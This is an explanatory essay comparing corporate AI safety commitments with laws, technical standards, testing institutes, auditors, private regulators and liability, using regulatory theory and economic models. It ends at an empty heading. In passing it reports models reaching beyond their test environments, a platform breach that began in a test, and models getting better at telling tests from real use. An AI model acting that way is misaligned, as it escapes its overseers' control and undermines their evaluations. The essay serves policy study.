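# How corporate AI safety commitments fit with regulation, standards and oversight bodies

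## The instruments and how they differ

Corporate AI safety commitments are public promises by the developers of advanced AI systems about how they will test, secure and release their models. Seven American companies made the best-known early set to the White House in July 2023, when no law required them to. Since then, the European Union and a few US states have passed laws, governments have founded institutes to test models, and committees are working on technical standards. A company that now promises to test its next model for dangerous abilities may therefore be repeating a legal duty, anticipating one, or offering something no law requires.

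Most of this activity concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which statutes often define by the amount of computation used to train them (more than 10^26 operations, for example). The risks at issue are severe misuse and loss of control. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In cybersecurity, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked attackers already use such systems. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to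 regain it. Bengio and colleagues, working from research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time were not capable of this. Lesser versions of the problem have appeared since. By September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their environments during testing, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

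A government trying to judge these risks knows much less about a model than the company that built it. The developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this to itself, sometimes for good reasons such as security or trade secrets. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Even a regulator that read every file the company holds could still not know whether the model is safe, because the developer doesn't fully know either. Nobody can yet give the kind of quantified assurance about a model that older safety-critical industries often have to give about their systems, and models have become better at telling a test from real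 use.

Commercial interest will not reliably close the gap either. Much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who never bought it, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Lawmakers struggle to keep up because major statutes take years and the best models improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

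### Five instruments

A **voluntary commitment** is a company's public promise about safety that no law required at the time. Many now take the form of a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The company chooses the wording and can leave difficult questions unanswered. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research centre GovAI, points out that the 2023 promises included red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but didn't explain how the results would affect a decision to release.

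**Legislation** binds everyone within its scope, including companies that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. The main examples are the EU's AI Act, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine contain the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. On these duties, a law differs from a voluntary commitment mostly in who has to comply and what happens to those who do not. The texts also differ in the harms they cover. The US bills define catastrophe by high thresholds for deaths (more than 50 to 100) and damage (more than $1 billion), while the European text also covers harms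 such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

A **technical standard** is a specification, agreed in a standards body, for how to do, measure or manage something. It is not binding on its own, but it gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract or a law gives it legal effect. EU law does this with harmonised standards, which the Commission requests. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, those who follow it have a presumption of conformity, meaning that they count as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. Providers of general-purpose AI models can similarly use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act. The companies at the White House in 2023 also pledged to work with standards bodies, as the American standards organisation ANSI highlighted in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security,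 and Trust* (2023).

**Public research funding** pays for knowledge that the other instruments depend on, such as how to measure a dangerous capability or explain why a model produced a given output. It places no duty on a developer that takes no grant. Its influence is indirect but could be large, because auditors cannot check a property that nobody knows how to measure, and courts cannot easily enforce it. Governments have often endorsed this research in general terms. Leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together in the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in research on interpreting and controlling models, but CSIS found few concrete details on how the administration would do this.

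**Oversight bodies** are organisations that check AI developers and their models. They include regulators, which apply the law; public testing institutes, which evaluate models; and external auditors, who assess whether a developer's safety claims are true and its controls work.

| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
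| Voluntary commitments | The company, sometimes in talks with a government | Companies that sign | Mainly the company; outsiders see what it publishes | Bad publicity; legal action only if some law applies | Days or weeks, in either direction |
| Legislation | A parliament or state legislature | Every developer within its scope | A regulator, public prosecutor or court | Fines, orders or lawsuits | Usually years |
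| Technical standards | Committees of a standards body | Those who adopt them, or whom a law or contract obliges | The company or a certifier | Loss of a certificate, a contract or a legal presumption | Often years |
| Public research funding | The funder, in the terms of a grant | Recipients of the money | The funder | Loss or repayment of the grant | With each budget |
| Oversight: regulators | The legislature; the regulator adds guidance | Every developer within their remit | Their own staff | Fines or orders | Guidance in months, new powers only by new law |
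| Oversight: testing institutes | The institute and the company, by agreement | Companies that agree to testing | The institute's scientists | Usually no penalty | Weeks or months, by a new agreement |
| Oversight: external auditors | A contract, standard or statute | The company under audit | The auditor | A critical report; more only if a law or contract adds it | With each contract or change of law |

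The instruments also differ in speed. The EU enacted the AI Act in 2024. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those providers a year later. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes this delay to the late arrival of harmonised standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. California moved faster, although Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 before signing S.B. 53 a year later. A company can change its own commitments whenever it chooses, which is an advantage when new evidence calls for tighter safeguards but a weakness when a competitor is about to release a model.

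### The power to compel

Regulators and testing institutes have very different legal positions, though people often speak of them together as if both were government watchdogs. The EU's AI Office is a regulator. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, it sent providers its first formal requests for information. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thought rather misleading. The Commission can back such requests with fines.

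The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), usually need a developer's consent to test its models. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That report is old and covers only one institute's first months, and CAISI has since added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. But testing still depends on consent. In spring 2026 the White House considered requiring the most capable models to pass a government process before release, but the June order set up a voluntary scheme, according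 to CSIS. An advantage of consent is that a company has less reason to hide a flaw from a body that cannot punish it. However, it can also refuse testing or hand over the model too late for the findings to matter.

Governments can sometimes compel a developer without any AI regulator. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block access by non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill still in committee in late November 2026, would create a more tailored power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. The breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, which preceded the bill by days, began inside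 an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch.

An auditor's access, and the consequences of its findings, depend on the contract or statute that governs the audit. Illinois has made third-party evaluation compulsory for frontier developers, while under the California and New York laws developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes a promise to use external auditors, but it names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

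### From July 2023 to September 2026

The White House announced the first company commitments on 21 July 2023. Governments met at Bletchley Park that November and in Seoul in May 2024, where companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK Government. The EU enacted its AI Act the next month. The Code of Practice followed in July 2025, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August. Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December. In June 2026 the US administration set up its voluntary scheme for access to models before release. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and on 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

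### Two questions

Disputes over these instruments tend to confuse whether one instrument changes what another achieves with whether any single instrument could manage the risks alone. Answering one question does not settle the other. No instrument might be enough alone, and some might still weaken each other, for instance if a company's reassuring promise makes a legislature feel less pressure to act. Or law might be enough by itself and still work better with good standards.

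The companies that made promises in 2023 intended them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Ee and O'Brien asked at the time whether the promises would become a "building block for or a blocker to regulation". Later events fit both readings. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. The promises may have helped convince legislators that the duties were workable, but they may also have set an upper limit on what legislators dared to ask for.

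Laws and public funding can also work against other laws. A federal statute can override state law (preemption), and Congress is divided over whether a federal AI law should replace stronger state rules or only weaker ones. The AI Action Plan recommended giving less federal AI funding to states whose regulations the administration considers onerous, so funding can also be used to discourage state legislation.

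Sufficiency needs a narrower definition than usual, because one statute could create a regulator, order audits, refer to standards and pay for research, and it would be odd to call that relying on legislation alone. An instrument should count as sufficient if it could do the job when the others are missing or weak. Some people in power think that company promises could do this. After signing the Accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

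The evidence on both questions varies widely in kind and quality. Regulatory theory and formal models can show the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, but seldom its size. Older industries have long records of accidents and reforms, although the analogy with AI may not hold. Company documents and compliance scores show what firms promised and disclosed, but it is harder to tell from them whether anyone is safer as a result. Legal texts define duties precisely, but the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. The records of standards bodies, testing institutes and research funders help answer narrower questions, such as those about speed and access. The incidents of 2026 come closest to testing the instruments under strain, but they are few, and the public knows of several because the companies chose to report them. Bengio and colleagues found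 little evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, which they attribute partly to the lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

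## Regulatory theory on combining self-regulation with law

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues for studying how to combine state regulation with self-regulation, because firms, industry associations and individual consciences already enforce rules of their own, which state regulation can help or hinder. Scholars of business regulation had long argued mostly over whether there should be more of it or less. Much of the theory on combining the two comes from nursing homes, meat plants and factories rather than AI companies, and it depends on conditions that may not hold for frontier AI.

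### The enforcement pyramid

Most regulators at the time believed that companies comply when persuaded, while most academics believed they comply when they fear punishment. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and followed inspectors in industries such as pharmaceuticals, coal mining and nursing homes, and he found evidence for both views. For-profit nursing homes quite often agreed to expensive changes where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, but other managers talked about responsibility and did nothing.

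Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that neither persuasion nor punishment works alone. Firms focused on profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mostly punishes will offend managers who meant to comply, and some of them will stop policing themselves and look for loopholes. Punishment also leaves inspectors less time for inspections, because they have to go to court.

Their solution was tit-for-tat, a strategy that John Scholz had already applied to regulation. He modelled the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner, although both do better by cooperating than by fighting. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator starts out cooperative, punishes a firm as soon as it cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. A persistent cheat can exploit this regulator only once, and an honest firm is never punished. The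 strategy needs repeated dealings, because a firm that expects no further dealings has little to lose by cheating. It also needs a regulator that can detect cheating.

The enforcement pyramid turns this strategy into a procedure. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil and then criminal penalties, and finally suspends and then revokes the firm's licence. The firm can stop the escalation at any step by complying, so fewer cases reach each higher level. A companion pyramid applies to a whole industry. The state begins with self-regulation and, if the industry performs badly, moves to enforced self-regulation and then to direct government rules with increasingly automatic punishment.

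Ayres and Braithwaite claimed that agencies with the most severe sanctions would need to use them least, provided that they also had milder ones. An agency whose only power is to close a company down can't credibly threaten to do so over a late report. If the claim is right, a voluntary commitment should work better when a strict law backs it, even if regulators never enforce that law.

How well this works in practice is harder to judge. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a page on his own website, lists several studies as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime, but he is not neutral. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) asked what the pyramid and tit-for-tat could offer a government department that struggled to redeploy its inspectors. Both guide how an agency responds to breaches, so they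 are little help if the agency doesn't find them.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Enforced self-regulation lies between a company's own promises and detailed government rules. The company writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. Braithwaite set out the idea in a 1982 article. According to *Regulatory Theory*, a later collection of essays, the article mattered because it recognised how much businesses contribute to successful regulation but still gave the state a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. The AI equivalent would be a safety framework that a regulator had to approve and could enforce. If a law only requires a developer to publish its framework, without a regulator's approval, the company still decides how strict its rules will be.

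In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use the title phrase for a broader category that includes this arrangement and some looser ones, and they ask when it works better than the alternatives. Technology-based regulation tells a firm which equipment or methods to use. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its risks and plan how to control them, but lets the firm choose the controls. If information and enforcement cost nothing, any of the three would work. In practice, the choice depends on how similar and stable the firms are, and on how cheaply the government can measure the good or harm they do.

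| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike and their technology is stable** | Rules about technology or about results | Rules about technology |
| **Firms differ, or their technology changes quickly** | Rules about results | Rules about management |

Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. The Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules require each meat or poultry plant to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor those points and keep records. The plant does not need advance approval for its plan, but the department can inspect the plan and take its own samples. A plant that ships contaminated food breaks the rules even if its plan looks good.

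A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, required much less. Companies had to analyse their use of these chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, but they did not have to carry out the plan, and the public could not read it. Lawmakers face the same choice with AI, since they can require a company to write a safety framework without requiring it to follow that framework.

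Frontier AI belongs fairly clearly in the bottom right corner of the table. Developers use broadly similar methods, but these change within months, and nobody can directly measure how far a safeguard has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The duties common to the texts CSIS compared, such as writing a safety framework, are effectively management-based regulation. However, this kind of regulation works only if the regulator can tell good planning from bad and make sure firms follow through. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms otherwise probably won't carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public.

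### Principles or rules

A legislature that chooses management-based regulation still has to decide how specific its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles (AI systems should be safe and secure) with specific rules (developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a stated protocol). Compliance with rules is usually easier to check, and companies know what is required of them. But rules go out of date, and a company may satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they take more work to enforce because the regulator has to judge each case.

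Most requirements fall between these extremes. Schuett and colleagues judge how specific a requirement should be by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. That depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives fit the aim of the law, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise the body that does it.

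Schuett and colleagues give responsible capability scaling as one example. Most safety frameworks contain this kind of policy, which sets capability thresholds, tests for them and a commitment to pause if the necessary safeguards aren't ready. They concluded that a legal requirement to have such a policy should stay fairly abstract for now. The risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, attempts to set thresholds were at an early stage, there were no best practices for the tests, and experts disagreed about which safeguards would be adequate. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies also lacked the expertise to write the details, because most of the people who had it worked at the companies. They thought a statute could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments, but that regulators should begin by overseeing the policies that companies had written.

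The case for principles is weakest on incentives. By the same set of questions, either more specific rules or considerable oversight is needed when companies' interests differ from the public's, and Schuett and colleagues assume that they do. They choose oversight. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers apply the principles, governments would urgently build up their own expertise, and the rules would probably become more specific over time. Their case for principles therefore depends on this oversight, and a government that adopts the flexible wording without it is following only the part of their advice that suits the companies.

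Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This seems plausible, since it is often easier to find fault with a plan than to write one. But an assessor who knows much less than the company may miss important faults. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

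### Which instruments go together

*Smart Regulation* (1998), a book on environmental policy by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, examines which policy instruments help each other and which interfere. Requirements to publish information complement almost any other instrument, since regulators, customers and neighbours can all use the information. A voluntary programme can complement a law if the law sets a minimum and the programme encourages firms to go further. But a rule that prescribes a particular technology can undermine a pollution tax, because the tax works by letting each firm find its own cheapest way to cut emissions. Some combinations work best in sequence, for example when a government lets an industry regulate itself and brings in binding rules only if that fails. Other instruments duplicate each other, so combining them only adds to the cost.

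Gunningham and Grabosky also added two sides to the enforcement pyramid. Alongside the state, an industry can discipline its own members, and third parties such as insurers, banks and campaign groups can put pressure on a firm. A regulator that lacks a suitable sanction may be able to use one held by the industry or a third party.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four sources of outside pressure on AI companies: insurance, auditing, procurement and investor due diligence. In commercial property, higher premiums in disaster-prone areas have led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. AI insurers could similarly charge companies more for poor safeguards.

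Moreira Tomei and colleagues calculate the value of an AI investment to a company as its expected return minus a penalty, which grows with the uncertainty of the return and the company's dislike of risk. The formula shows the limits of a market-based approach, because harm to outsiders counts only if something, such as the threat of a lawsuit, makes it a cost for the company. The market mechanisms therefore depend partly on law, and they do not claim that market forces alone could protect society.

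The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave a more formal reason for using several instruments. In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), he showed that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments. Each target is an equation and each instrument is an unknown that the government can choose, and a system with more equations than unknowns usually has no solution. Two instruments that affect every target in the same proportions count as one. Suppose a government wants AI companies to test their models thoroughly and report accidents promptly, but can only fine them for accidents. Higher fines encourage testing, but they also give companies a reason to hide accidents, so there may be no level of fine that achieves both aims. If the government can also offer legal protection to companies that report quickly, it can use the fine to encourage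 testing and the protection to encourage reporting.

Tinbergen's rule supports a mix of institutions less strongly than it may appear to. A single statute can contain a fine, a reporting duty and a power to inspect, which Tinbergen would count as three instruments, so the rule is not an argument against relying on legislation alone. The rule also assumes that the government knows how strongly each instrument affects each target. Nobody knows this for AI, which is a reason to keep some spare instruments, since one that looked redundant may turn out to be the only one that works.

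### Private regulators

Governments that lack the expertise for close oversight could let someone else supply it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose an independent sector of private regulators. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators might oversee.) They argue that legislatures and agencies cannot turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly enough, which they call a technical deficit. They also argue that handing the task to industry standards bodies creates a democratic deficit, because many of the decisions are about values and the people making them do not answer to voters.

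Under their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve these outcomes, and audits them afterwards. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose between several. The private regulators set requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. They have a commercial reason to invent better methods, such as software that automatically samples and audits a bank's transactions. A successful regulator could work in many countries, with a licence from each.

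In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government authorises several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would get protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when their customers misuse their models. Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models because developers now update their models almost weekly. He argues that the certifying bodies should compete so that different approaches can be tested against each other. A California bill, S.B. 813, proposed a similar scheme.

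Because Ball's scheme is voluntary, it would reach only developers that value its protection from liability, whereas Hadfield and Clark's would also reach those that want no oversight. A company that doubts a court would ever hold it liable has little reason to join Ball's scheme. Victims of misuse would also lose a possible claim against developers that join. This may be a good bargain for the public, but only if certificates are hard to earn.

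One objection to both schemes is that developers will choose whichever regulator asks least of them, so regulators will compete to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking each regulator's results against the required outcomes. Ball also says that his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Checking results is a convincing safeguard where harm is frequent, since a government can count fraudulent payments and car crashes. It is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator of frontier AI might have a spotless record for years before a disaster. Governments could instead audit the regulators' methods, perhaps by checking whether they find flaws planted in a test model, but this would take some of the expertise that the regulators were meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't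 work in all circumstances.

Capture is the other main danger. Officials who deal with the same few firms for years may come to share their outlook, and a private regulator that gets most of its income from two or three developers seems especially exposed. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the cooperation they recommended also makes capture more likely. Their remedy, tripartism, gives citizens' groups access to the regulator's information, a seat at negotiations and the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. This would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than for nursing homes, because some of the information would be dangerous in the wrong hands and few citizens' groups have the staff to interpret it.

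### Verification without an independent verifier

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a more technical paper, also raises the need for outsiders. It assesses twenty mechanisms for governing inference, the running of a trained model. They include ways to monitor how customers use a model, verify which model a provider is running, and switch a model off. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. The paper also rates how useful each mechanism would be under domestic regulation, international agreement, industry self-regulation, and control by cloud platforms and marketplaces.

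Self-regulation does worst, with only one mechanism as a central lever, compared with seven under domestic regulation and ten for platforms. That mechanism is access to a model's written reasoning, which providers currently show in quite different ways. Ansari thinks they could agree on a common approach more easily than a law could impose one. Another twelve mechanisms can play a supporting role, because the big providers already operate them and could commit to a shared baseline.

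Three verification mechanisms get the lowest rating, "blocked": secure hardware that attests to what a provider is running, hardware-backed certificates for each job, and cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. Each needs a trusted third party to make its evidence meaningful, and companies that set and apply their own standards cannot be that party. Ansari concludes that voluntary governance alone cannot operate this layer of verification.

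The conclusion depends heavily on Ansari's definition of self-regulation, in which providers govern themselves without an independent certification institution. An industry group that set up accredited laboratories or brought in independent auditors would fall outside this definition, and the ratings could rise. The finding is therefore evidence against promises that nobody independent checks, but it does not show that a government has to do the checking. A statute would not solve the problem immediately either, because the job certificates and cryptographic proofs still need research. Ansari rates both as irrelevant to domestic regulation for now.

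The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater assessed how ready seven of the twenty mechanisms are and agreed exactly on five, but did not assess how well they suit self-regulation.

### Does escalation suit frontier AI?

Some features of the industry suit the enforcement pyramid well. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could get to know each of them, and they release models often enough to need its goodwill repeatedly. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives after corporate scandals and found that they cared about their company's good name for its own sake, so publicity might serve as a mild sanction. A cooperative regulator would also probably hear of more incidents than one that punished every disclosure.

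However, a regulator using tit-for-tat has to tolerate a first offence to learn whom to trust. That is acceptable when the offence is poor record-keeping at a nursing home, but not when it could be the release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because no later punishment would undo the harm.

A regulator could deal with part of this problem by defining breaches to include skipped tests, missed reporting deadlines and departures from a company's own safety framework, so that it can escalate long before anyone is hurt. It could also start higher up the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators of new energy-efficiency requirements who were strict at first and became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and what they planned to do. Starting strict makes sense for a technology that regulators don't yet understand, but it requires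 definite rules to enforce, and Schuett and colleagues found that public bodies were not ready to specify the content of a scaling policy. A reasonable compromise would be to strictly enforce duties on access, reporting and record-keeping from the start, since these are easier to specify, and to stay flexible about safeguards.

Limited expertise within government is harder to work around. A regulator that can't tell whether a company has cheated can't use a tit-for-tat strategy, and it may punish an honest mistake while rewarding a dishonest firm with good paperwork. Early triggers help only with breaches that outsiders can see.

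The threat at the top of the pyramid may not be credible either. A government that regards a leading developer as a strategic asset will hesitate to suspend it, and political support for tough enforcement varies. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the US workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Ronald Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. The export controls that the US government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 were severe, but it had few milder sanctions designed for AI to try first. The EU has more of the middle steps, such as formal requests for information and fines. Even these work only on a company that cares about its future dealings with the regulator. A developer that expects its next model to determine who leads the industry may treat a later fine as a cost of getting there first.

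### What theory leaves open

Ayres and Braithwaite denied that any one way of regulating is best for every industry, and the later theories also depend on facts they don't provide. None of them predicts how large a fine must be to outweigh a few months' lead over a rival. They also don't settle whether company promises make a legislature more or less willing to act, which may differ between countries.

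Some of the disagreement is about values. People who agree on the odds of a catastrophe can still disagree about how much of that risk to accept in return for, say, faster medical research. Hadfield and Clark's complaint about a democratic deficit applies to any company or private regulator that settles this question for the public.

Theory also can't predict whether governments will acquire the necessary expertise in time. Schuett and colleagues want the state to build up that expertise urgently, while Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to develop the technology that regulators will need. The answer will depend on factors such as salaries, recruitment and access to the companies' models.

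## Formal models of commitments, law and liability

Economists have used formal models to study whether a company's promise makes a law more or less likely, and what promises, rules and the threat of lawsuits achieve together. In these models, each party has a stated goal and a few possible moves, and economists calculate which move serves it best. This makes it easier to see which assumption produces which result. The older models are about polluters and accidents in general, and the newer ones, which are about AI, leave out a great deal.

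### Promises under threat of a law

Companies sometimes agree to do more than the law requires because they fear a stricter law. Segerson and Miceli modelled this kind of deal between a regulator and a polluter in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). If the two sides fail to agree, a legislature may pass a law. The company therefore accepts any deal that costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes.

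Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a safety level s costs an AI developer s², and that a proposed law would require s = 10, at a cost of 100. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, its expected cost is 25, so the developer will commit to at most s = 5 to avoid it. If the chance is only 4%, the expected cost is 4 and the limit falls to s = 2. Even a law that is unlikely to pass can lead to a useful commitment, because the first safety improvements cost the least.

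Segerson and Miceli found that when a regulator negotiates with a single company, some agreement always suits both. A certain, moderate improvement is better for them than a gamble between a strict law and nothing, and the regulator avoids the effort of getting a bill passed. With several companies, an agreement is less likely because each would like the others to make the commitment that prevents the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have a reason to join, even though the rest benefit without doing anything.

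The bargaining range runs from the regulator's minimum, below which it would rather seek legislation that might not pass, to the developer's maximum. Where the deal falls in that range depends on bargaining power, which partly reflects how badly each side wants an agreement this year.

A company can also shift the range before talks begin. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a company that first makes a promise on its own and a regulator that then decides how hard to push for a law. Pushing takes staff time and political capital. The more the company already does, the less a law would add, so the regulator pushes less and the law becomes less likely.

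To continue the invented example, suppose each unit of safety is worth 20 to the public. The net benefit is then 20s − s², which is highest at s = 10. Suppose also that achieving a probability p of passing a law costs the regulator 200p². The regulator's best choice of p is 25% if the developer has promised nothing, and 16% if the developer has already promised s = 2.

| Illustrative figures | No promise | Promise of s = 2 before talks |
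|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law if talks fail | 25% | 16% |
| Developer's expected cost if talks fail | 25 | 19.4 |
| Most the developer will accept | s = 5 | s = 4.4 |
| Public's expected net benefit if talks fail | 12.5 | 41.1 |
| Least the regulator will accept | s = 0.6 | s = 2.3 |

The promise narrows the range from both ends. A tough regulator that can push the developer to its maximum now gets 4.4 instead of 5, so the public loses. A weak regulator that ends up near its own minimum would get 2.3 instead of 0.6, but a developer facing a weak regulator has no reason to make the promise. Fleckinger and Glachant prove in general that if talks will follow, a company makes an early promise only when the regulator's bargaining power is above some threshold, and that the promise then leaves the public worse off.

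The conclusion reverses if the regulator cannot strike deals and can only seek a law. The company then always promises some safeguards, and the public gains because those safeguards will be in place if the bill fails. In the example, the promise makes the stricter law less likely but still raises the public's expected net benefit from 12.5 to 41.1.

These results are fairly sensitive to the set-up. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, early promises make no difference to the public. Early promises help the public in an earlier model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, where the legislature acts before any deal is made and the deal includes a subsidy. In a 2000 model by Maxwell, Lyon and Steven Hackett, the pressure comes from consumers, who must pay to organise a campaign. A company can promise just enough to make the campaign not worth starting.

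The 2023 promises to the White House don't fully match either case that Fleckinger and Glachant compare. The companies dealt with a government, but it could not promise that Congress or California would refrain from legislating, and California later passed a law. The model also assumes that companies keep their promises. If a company can quietly drop its promise once the threat of legislation has passed, the regulator has given up a chance of a law and gained little.

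### Lawsuits and rules together

A company might take care even without a promise or rule if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares this incentive with regulation. Liability makes use of what companies know about their own risks, which is usually more than a regulator knows. But it may give a company too little reason to take care if the company couldn't pay for all the harm or might never face a successful lawsuit. Regulation works even on a company with few assets, but a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous each company is will set a rule that is too strict for some and too lax for others.

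A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $200 million. If a precaution that removed the risk cost $500 million, society should want it, but the developer would decline it. The precaution would be worthwhile for the developer only if it had more than $50 billion to lose, or more than $100 billion if victims had only an even chance of winning in court.

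Compulsory insurance with risk-based premiums could close part of this gap. A company's high stock market valuation would probably help less than it seems to, since much of that value could disappear after a disaster the company caused.

A regulator could order the precaution, but it may not know which developers need it. If only one of ten developers has a dangerous model and the regulator can't tell which, it has to impose $5 billion of precautions across all ten to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Shavell concluded that it is often best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator sets a minimum standard, which can be lower than it would need to be if nobody could sue, and the threat of lawsuits gives unusually risky companies a reason to do more.

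This division of labour between minimum standards and liability looks less reliable for frontier AI than for most industries, because developers don't fully know how dangerous their own models are. Liability will not make a developer more careful if it wrongly believes its model is safe, however large its assets. Protection against the worst risks therefore has to depend more on the minimum standard, which should probably require developers to investigate how dangerous their models are. Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits would also make safety depend more on the standard, because developers would have less reason to exceed it.

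### A weak rule in the wrong place

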